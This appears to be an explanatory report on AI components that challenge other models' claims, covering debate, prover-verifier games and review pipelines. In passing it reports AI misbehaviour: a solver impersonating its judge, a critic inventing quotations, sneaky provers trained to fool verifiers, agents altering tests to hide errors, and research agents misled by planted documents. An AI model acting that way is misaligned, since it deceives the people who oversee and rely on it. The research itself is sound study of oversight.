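# Adversarial components that test an AI system's claims

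## Why have a separate component attack an AI system's claims?

Some AI systems contain, or work alongside, a separate component that tries to prove their claims wrong. A claim is anything the system presents as true, such as that a proof holds, a bug is real or a task is complete. The attacking component is usually also a language model, either a different one or a new session of the same one, with instructions to look for faults. Song notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) that models now produce code, documents and analyses faster than people can review them, which creates part of the demand for such components.

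In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an agent (a language model that can run commands and work through many steps) reads the source code of an image-processing library and reports a critical security flaw. According to the report, one function copies image data into a 256-byte block of memory without checking the length, so an attacker could use a crafted image to overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the program. The flaw does not exist, because every path to that function goes through a loading routine that rejects data longer than 256 bytes.

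In this example, the agent is the generator, the model or agent that produces the claim. The challenger receives the report and the code, traces the function calls back to the loading routine, and files an objection. An objection is a specific, recorded reason for thinking a claim false or too strong, such as "the length check in the loading routine makes the overflow impossible." An adjudicator, which may be a model, a program or a person, then decides between the claim and the objection. Here a short script could do this by feeding the library an oversized image and monitoring the memory. The library refuses the image, so the adjudicator upholds the objection and the agent withdraws its report.

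Now suppose that the loading routine skips its check when someone compiles the library with an old compatibility option. The claim is then partly right, and the sensible response is a downgrade, which means lowering a claim's status, scope, severity or stated confidence without necessarily withdrawing it. Here, "critical flaw in the library" becomes "moderate flaw in builds with this option". Suppose instead that another function, which the challenger overlooked, calls the copying code directly. Then the flaw is real and the challenger has raised a false objection, meaning an objection to something correct. A false objection can waste time, and if the adjudicator believes this one, a real flaw goes unfixed.

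A challenger's performance over many claims can be described by its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision, the share of its objections that are correct. Suppose the agent files 100 reports, 40 of which are false, and the challenger objects to 30, including 24 of the false ones. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. Neither rate means much alone, since a challenger that objected to every report would have 100% recall but only 40% precision.

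The chance that an unchallenged report is real depends on the generator as well as the challenger. In the example, 70 reports go unchallenged and 54 of them (about 77%) are real. If 80 of the 100 reports had been false, a challenger that caught the same share of false reports and objected to the same share of real ones would leave 50 unchallenged, and only 18 of those (36%) would be real.

### How this differs from red teaming

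Red teaming also means assigning someone to attack. The term comes from American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet side. Today a security red team breaks into an organisation's network at the organisation's request, and an AI red team usually tries to provoke a model into harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Working instructions count as a success for the red team even if everything in them is true. A challenger instead looks for false claims, such as the report about the image library, which a filter for dangerous content would let through. Both methods rest on the theory that people and models look harder for faults when finding them is their job.

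### The generator as judge of its own work

Having the generator check itself would be cheaper than adding a separate component, but it can make answers less accurate. Several early papers reported that self-checking helped, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that it lowered accuracy when the models of the time had no outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again using the feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

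Huang and colleagues found that, in some cases where others had seen gains, the procedure had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevents a model from spoiling an answer that is already right. GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help but fell to 74.7% without it. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

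Those models are long out of date, and later results are mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that the models recovered robustly without outside help. Planted errors may be easy to correct, however, because they don't come from the model's own misunderstanding. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found significant gains from self-correction, and the gains were steadier when the method consulted outside sources. In contrast, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models went back over an answer, more than 90% of these reflections left it unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The unchanged answers include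 some that were already correct. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) still describes the reliability of unaided self-correction as contested.

Agents that can run code are in a better position, since they can test their work as well as reread it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten such agents test their work on command-line tasks. For each run, they located the first moment at which the agent had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests on the result to see whether the agent's own verdict was right. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when a check reported no error, the solution was correct only 52% of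 the time.

The averages in the image-library example explain that last figure. They imply that only about 31 of every 100 first solutions were correct. The agent's own check passed roughly 28 of those, but it also passed about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. The check's weakness is therefore its recall of wrong solutions, and a separate challenger can add the most by catching the ones it misses.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why such checks miss errors, using 249 cases in which an agent tested its own engineering simulation code and submitted it, but the code was wrong. The most common problem, found in 73% of cases, was that the tests left out relevant conditions. In 28.5%, the tests shared a mistake or an unexamined assumption with the code. For example, the model Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and used that misreading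 both in its program and to calculate the expected test results. Every test passed, but the code failed four of the five independent checks. In 12% of cases, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. Language models classified the cases. Because the percentages cover only failed submissions, they do not measure how often self-checking goes wrong overall.

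The main argument for a separate component is that a generator that has misunderstood something will tend to check its work against the same misunderstanding. Kimi K3's misread parameter is an example. Song makes the more general point that a model reviewing its own output in the same conversation shares training data, parameters and context with whatever produced the error. Models may also be partial to their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), all six models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models on questions about medical images.

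Hamdi and colleagues then split the job between two agents. One wrote the code, and the other wrote tests from the task specification. Only the tester could approve a submission, and it could run the program but not read its source or the coder's conversation. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as coder and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model wrote code alone in a single pass, the estimates were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

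Separation may not account for the whole gain, because the single-pass models could not run code and the study did not try Astra or Fable as lone agents with the same tools and budget. The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170 across both ways of assigning the roles. The results show more firmly that a model that is good at writing programs isn't necessarily good at testing them. Fable wrote the most correct single-pass code of 15 models, but only about half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 83% of Astra's.

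Asking the same model for a verdict in a new session is not enough either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated the chance that a finished software patch written by the same underlying model was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex reviewers estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. Telling reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, cut the share of failing patches that received a confident pass from 72% to 45% across the study's three models. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the new instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

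Asking a model to check for problems can still bring out an ability that it otherwise doesn't use. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models 108 tax problems whose facts contradicted each other. The four most accurate models declined to answer because of the contradiction in at most 15% of cases when solving the problems, but flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked to verify the input. However, the verification step also reported missing information in 80% of clean inputs, which would produce many false objections if anyone acted on that label.

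### Human precedents

Institutions have long assigned people to argue against claims. Pope Sixtus V created the best-known office of this kind in the late sixteenth century, as Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023). The Promoter of the Faith, popularly called the devil's advocate, had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. The Catholic Church eliminated the traditional position in 1983, when it streamlined the canonization process.

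After its military intelligence failed to foresee the war of October 1973, Israel followed the recommendation of a commission of inquiry and set up a small permanent unit in the intelligence directorate to argue against prevailing assessments. The unit's head, a colonel, reports to the chief of military intelligence and not to the head of the research department whose work the unit attacks. This protects the unit's independence but does not oblige anyone to listen to it. In September 2023 the unit wrote twice to senior decision-makers to warn of a possible Hamas attack, yet the attack of 7 October still came as a surprise. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) lists the suppression of dissent among the causes. The unit's poor record may also have played a part, though this is speculation. Its head said in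 2008 that its contrary assessments seldom turned out to be right.

American intelligence considered a similar mechanism in the mid-1970s, after the same war, but the effort ended without a decision to set one up. According to Marchio, its lessons helped lead to later bodies such as the Red Cell, which the CIA created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1974, some officials thought the role was artificial and would push its holder towards ever more extreme positions. The proposal also had a challenger but no adjudicator, in this report's terms, and one official asked what policymakers could do, beyond worrying, with a contrary view that nobody had grounds for calling correct.

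In engineering, independent verification and validation uses a disinterested third party to check whether a product meets its specification (verification) and whether it does what its users need (validation). The parties can use the written specification to settle disputes, but an intelligence estimate has no equivalent.

Despite its long history, assigned dissent does not clearly improve human decisions. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, and the experimenters scripted the messages so that the dissenter's arguments were identical in every group. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to weigh both sides, whereas the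 devil's advocate led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

The follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), counted and rated the solutions that people proposed to a management problem. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which everyone knew the advocate really held the view. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) gives the role some modest support. Among 25 planning groups, those with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a counter-proposal.

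An AI challenger is always a devil's advocate in Nemeth's sense, since someone has told it to object. However, her experiments measured how listeners think and did not test whether a group catches a factual error. They are most relevant to systems in which a person judges by reading arguments and may discount an objection because the challenger had to produce one. They are much less relevant to the script that feeds an oversized image to the library, because the result is the same whoever asked for the test.

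## Is it easier to refute a false claim than to make a true one?

Someone who makes a claim has to get everything right, while a challenger only has to find one mistake. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. If the generator gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole proof is correct only about 37% of the time. The challenger can refute any of the other proofs by finding one bad step, though the theorem may still be true.

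The challenger's advantage shrinks quickly if it doesn't know where to look. If one step in a 100-step argument is flawed and the challenger has time to check only 10 steps, chosen at random, it finds the flaw 10% of the time. With ten flawed steps, its chance of finding at least one rises to 67%, so random checking works fairly well on careless work but badly on an argument that is nearly right. Some arguments, such as long calculations, allow a better search. If the challenger can tell whether the result after step 50 is correct, it knows which half contains the error, and it can keep halving the remaining steps until it finds the error, which takes at most seven checks.

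### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on this asymmetry, for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Each debater is the generator of its own answer and the challenger of its opponent's, and the judge is the adjudicator. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

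"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its most damaging reply at every turn, so the outcome is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make.

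The paper makes this precise by replacing the person with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If a model can give it a solution to check, it can settle the questions in NP. If a challenger can then raise one objection, it can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that for question q there is an answer x that H accepts whatever objection y the challenger raises. Further exchanges extend the range again, and if their number can grow with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

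For example, a weak judge can settle a dispute over how many primes there are below a trillion. The generator states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the challenger says which. The generator then splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

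However, the challenger in this example must know which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge gets the final, simple question right. Irving and colleagues warned that people might get it wrong by sticking with what they already believed.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge chose the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images. This figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, which suggests that a challenger benefits from a fixed claim to attack. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, so the experiment favoured the honest debater more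 than a debate in words would.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption about computing power mattered when people played the game. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

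Suppose, for example, that the generator claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The generator divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. At least one of these subclaims must be false, but to identify a false one, the challenger would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The halving strategy from the prime-counting game therefore fails, even though the challenger knows that the original claim is false.

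*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presents a game that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge, so they can no longer focus on one disputed part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that still zooms in on subclaims but changes the challenger's job. The generator (the prover) breaks its claim into subclaims, and the challenger (the estimator) only has to state how probable each one is. The generator then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. If the generator named the right direction, its reward is larger the further the estimate is from the truth. In the last round, human judgement replaces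 the estimates.

Suppose a false argument consists of ten blocks, one of which contains an error that neither side can locate. The challenger gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. The generator has to pick a block without knowing where the error is, so it will probably pick a sound one, and the challenger's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the generator then repeats this with ten smaller parts, the next estimate is off by about one point. The generator therefore gains very little from an error it can't find itself.

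Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for this game. An honest challenger can win on average against a dishonest generator, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest generator can always win, but only if it can answer its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

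For example, suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the conclusion would require flaws in a quarter of the supportive studies, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step proof, a single error is enough, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their game will reject some correct arguments for being too delicate. They consider this reasonable when the parts of an argument depend on imprecise human judgement, but it fits mathematical proof poorly. The computation required by the challenger's strategy also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each split must have few parts. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

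*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the game and strengthens the guarantees. The challenger can now either show that the generator's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins outright, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Honesty is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each question instead of an average.

The new game also shows when blind checking is good enough. Suppose the generator reports that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, when there is no majority. At least a quarter of the papers it lists as supportive must then be mislabelled, so each random check has at least a one in four chance of finding a mislabelled paper, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. If the generator instead reports that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mislabelled paper would be enough to remove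 the majority. The challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, but the rules let it object to the argument's sensitivity instead.

In general, a random check made with the right probabilities succeeds at least one time in ρ. Li and colleagues also proved that no game can do fundamentally better if human judgements are a black box, which can be queried but not predicted from any pattern. For the 100-step proof, this leaves no real shortcut over checking every step unless the challenger has its own knowledge of where errors tend to occur.

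### Training generators to be easy to check

A generator can also learn to write arguments whose flaws are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a generator through a game on school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

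Each round starts by training a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier until its sneaky solutions are as convincing as its correct ones. Those solutions go into the training data for the next verifier. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler.

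The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, it reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, but the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The contractors also found later sneaky solutions harder to judge, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

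Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, as measured by computing power, while a verifier of equal size did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The method also needs known answers for training. Developers have since trained models for mathematics at scale with a related method in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

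### Experiments with debate

Early successes relied on giving the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that only they could read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Debate helps less when the judge can also read the story, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages.

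*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the solver also defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as it did without the critic.

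The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on many exchanges for its power, but leaving the rebuttals out would save money on computation.

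Discussion without an assigned challenger can make models' answers less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read each other's reasoning over two rounds and then vote. Compared with a vote on their first answers, accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups. On a broad test of knowledge it fell in seven, in the worst case from 40% to 28%, while on school mathematics it rose in six. When models changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers instructed them to use the other answers as advice, so the experiment is better evidence about conformity than about refutation.

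Human judges become somewhat more accurate after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, whereas hearing from a single advocate produced no improvement. Results for model judges varied. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

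People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but it can help both false claims and false objections.

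Debaters can learn in training to trick the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

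The critic exploited the judge as well. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded, because only rejections earned it reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a rebuttal made that judge more reliable.

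Kenton and colleagues then used the true answers to train the critic separately. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

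## How does an attack on a claim proceed?

In most of the debate experiments, the critic could only argue. A working challenger can usually also search the web, read files and run programs, which gives it six main moves:

- Search for a counterexample. If the claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the challenger tries values until it reaches n = 40, which gives 41 × 41.
- Recompute a number. A report states that sales rose by 20%, from 40 million to 50 million, but the rise is 25%.
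- Check a cited source. A report cites a trial as evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks, but the trial measured only blood pressure.
- Look for prior work. An agent announces the first solution to an open problem, and a search finds one from 1975.
- Test a hidden assumption. A trading strategy looks profitable only because the program uses each day's closing price to choose trades earlier that day.
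- Run the thing. An agent reports that its program can sort any list, and the program crashes on an empty one.

Most of these moves depend on something outside the model, such as a document, a dataset or a working program. The challenger in *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's memory instead. It questions the numbers, logic, causal reasoning and core assumptions in a draft answer. A second agent defends the draft, and a third checks the disputed facts, also from memory. A judge accepts the draft, orders a revision or sends the system back to make a new plan.

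Allowing up to three rounds of questioning instead of one raised MAVEN's accuracy from 87% to 90% on questions about common misconceptions, and from 77% to 82% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. But a method that merges several answers without an assigned challenger reached 94% on the misconception questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 86% on the multi-step questions by itself. MAVEN uses a different model, so the comparison with Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of the questioning. Still, these results don't suggest that well-organised questions can replace looking things up.

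### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) documents a complete procedure for attacking reports of software defects. One person ran it for 31 days on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Each claim is that a particular defect exists, and the agents that make and attack these claims are mainly versions of Anthropic's Claude.

First, three or more agents search for candidate defects at the same time, each with its own part of the software and its own background material, such as past vulnerabilities, a list of the most frequently edited code or the text of a specification. Before reporting a candidate, an agent must explain why the defect might not be exploitable. Once a few candidates have gone through the later stages, the search agents learn which ones survived and why, then start another round.

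In stage A, one agent argues that the defect is real while two others argue that it isn't. The opponents attack the claim's weak points, such as whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and whether the necessary conditions can occur together. They see only the claim, not the supporter's reasoning, so that the supporter's framing doesn't influence them. The claim survives if the supporter makes a plausible case and neither opponent can refute it with evidence from the code.

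Stage B repeats this with two supporters and three opponents, who receive different amounts of information. One opponent gets everything the agents have established so far, another gets only the claim, and a third, a stronger model, gets a selective summary. Agarwal considers disagreement from an agent without the background more informative than agreement among agents who have all read the same material.

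Stage C is an empirical gate, so nobody reports a defect to the software's maintainers until a test has confirmed it. Agarwal added this rule after dozens of agents had agreed on a flaw that did not exist. If a test can't run on the researcher's own computer, agents set up a rented machine for it. Nobody can run the text of a standard, so for the C++ standard the test is whether compilers implement the passage differently or whether the standards committee accepts the correction. Opposing agents also review the severity rating at this stage and usually lower it.

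In Stage D, cross-model review, a different model from the generator, usually from another developer, examines the claim. This critic gets a short summary and some starting points in the code. If it refutes only part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage for refinement. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, the critic was OpenAI's Codex. It found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the Claude agents had approved, and it also found 3 bugs that the agents had missed.

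Altogether, the procedure rejected about 135 of about 171 candidate security defects, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. In the two later campaigns that used the settled version of the procedure, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

The shares for each stage do not quite fit the total. At those rates, stages A and B would leave about 37 candidates, and about 36 survived to the end, so the last two stages can have rejected only one or two. Yet Agarwal credits the cross-model critic alone with about five rejections. Some campaigns added candidates partway through, which may explain the mismatch. One person also assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, with no second rater. The figures still support the broader point that most candidates were rejected at the first stage, which uses the fewest resources.

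A kill rate doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct, since a challenger that threw out four candidates in five at random would have the same rate. The best evidence that the surviving candidates were real comes from outsiders. Four defects received CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and maintainers accepted eight other security-related fixes. Nobody checked the rejected candidates in a comparable way, so it is unknown how many real defects they included beyond the one that Agarwal later rescued.

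The kill rate also depends heavily on what the generator supplies. In the review of the C++ standard, about 20 of 23 candidates survived the challenge, nearly all of them wording errors. The low kill rate there does not mean the challengers were worse.

The study included no ablation, meaning a repeat of the experiment with one part removed, so it can't show whether the results came mainly from the instructions to refute, the restricted information, the tests or the second model. A single operator with expertise in the field ran every campaign, and nobody has independently replicated them.

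The procedure also changed while it was in use. Agarwal distilled 56 rules from failures and near misses during the work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and about 30 of them carried over to a similar library. In the first OpenSSL campaign, more than 80 agents found no flaw worth a CVE identifier. About 15 agents found two such flaws in libfuse with a version of the adversarial procedure. The better result may reflect a better procedure, or libfuse may have been an easier target. Agarwal chose the targets and could overrule the agents, and does not count any of the vulnerabilities as an autonomous discovery.

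### Attacking the measurement first

An automated research system can make hundreds of claims that all depend on the program that scores its experiments. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments for 12 to 48 hours without human help. If its scoring program were wrong, the system would optimize for the wrong goal in every later experiment. The attack therefore targets that program before any experiments begin.

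An agent called the Builder writes the scoring program. A second agent, the Critic, reviews it in a fresh context, without having seen the Builder's session. The Critic looks for wrongly calculated scores and for leakage, which occurs when a model gets information it should not have, such as the answers it must predict. If the Critic finds a serious problem, the program goes back to the Builder. Otherwise a third agent, the Tester, writes and runs automated tests. The loop ends when every test passes or after a maximum number of iterations.

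In a task on forecasting road traffic, the Critic found that a forecasting model's input data could sometimes include the hours it was supposed to predict, and that one error score used a weekly cycle where the standard benchmark uses a daily one. The Builder corrected both mistakes, the Critic approved the new version, and all 23 of the Tester's checks passed. The whole process took about 40 minutes. In a currency-trading task, the Critic caught a calculation that used the day's closing price before anyone could have known it.

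The number of iterations is limited because a model told to find problems will keep finding something to object to. Hogan and colleagues report that 5 to 10 iterations are enough to resolve every substantive problem, and that the remaining objections concern style or trivia. But they also describe problems that the loop missed. In a task on electricity use, some forecasts had suspiciously small errors, probably because of leakage. The system flagged these results in its progress reports but did not automatically exclude them.

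The researchers measured what two other parts of AlphaLab contribute by removing them, but they did not remove the Critic, so the evidence for its value comes from the examples. The Critic uses little compute, since building and attacking the scoring program accounted for only 0.5% to 1% of the text that the models processed in a campaign.

### Keeping the two sides apart

Refute-or-Promote and AlphaLab both restrict what the challenger sees. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) also measures whether the two sides end up making the same points. Its system, VerifyAgent, checks research hypotheses against published papers. It first retrieves papers and lists claims, marking each "supported", "contested", "refuted" or "unknown". A supported claim needs an exact quotation from a paper's abstract.

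An Advocate then looks for evidence that would move claims from unknown to supported, while a Skeptic checks the supported claims for contrary results, weak methods and overgeneralisation. Neither sees the other's work. An Arbitrator reads the work of both and updates the claims' statuses. All three are the same model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, with different instructions, so the Advocate and the Skeptic might drift towards the same position.

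To guard against this, the system turns each side's claims into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then compares the two sides' average embeddings. If their similarity exceeds 0.85, where 1 is the maximum, both sides run again with instructions not to repeat the other's claims.

On 40 hypotheses about language models, the average similarity was 0.852 for VerifyAgent, compared with 0.918 for a debate in which both sides had the same instructions. VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, against 15.4% for the debate. But a single critic with no opponent marked 20.1%, only 1.9 percentage points fewer than VerifyAgent. An automatic audit put the hallucination rate at 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

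The guard is a doubtful measure of disagreement. Even VerifyAgent's average similarity was slightly above the threshold for a collapse of the two roles. Embeddings also reflect a sentence's topic, so "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" can look very similar. An instruction to avoid overlap could therefore steer the Skeptic away from the most relevant objection. Eze had no agreed verdicts on the hypotheses for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the contested claims deserved that status.

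The loop stops when fewer than 10% of the claims change in a round. In 77.5% of runs, it stopped with more than 30% of the claims still unresolved. Always running three rounds hardly helped, since 85.0% of those runs still ended with more than 30% unresolved. In this test, more argument about the same evidence could not settle much, because the system received no useful answers to its requests for clarification and the quotations came only from abstracts.

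### Checking a finished report claim by claim

A challenger can also wait until the generator has finished. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on agents that search the web and write long reports. For 100 research questions, they planted documents in the search results to support a specific false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program had a feature that does not exist. No report reached these conclusions without the planted documents. With them, 60% to 76% of the reports by DeerFlow, an open-source research agent, reached them, depending on the underlying model.

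The challenger picks out the claims that matter to the report's conclusion, then searches for evidence on each. It keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects claims that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes claims that lack sufficient evidence. This process reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion to between 20% and 58%.

Telling the original agent to verify important claims as it worked reduced the share to between 37% and 57%. Using both methods together gave the lowest share for two of the three models, but for Intern-S1-Pro the share was 62%, higher than the 57% or 58% with either method alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the challenger may have found the planted documents again and accepted them. The challenger used the same model as the original agent and searched the same contaminated collection.

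The models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three in this experiment, all rejected when asked to check them directly. The failure therefore seems to come partly from how the challenger gathered evidence. Excluding the report's own sources from the search might have helped, but the study did not test this. It also counted only false conclusions, so it doesn't show how many correct claims the challenger weakened or deleted.

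### Aletheia and the checking of proofs

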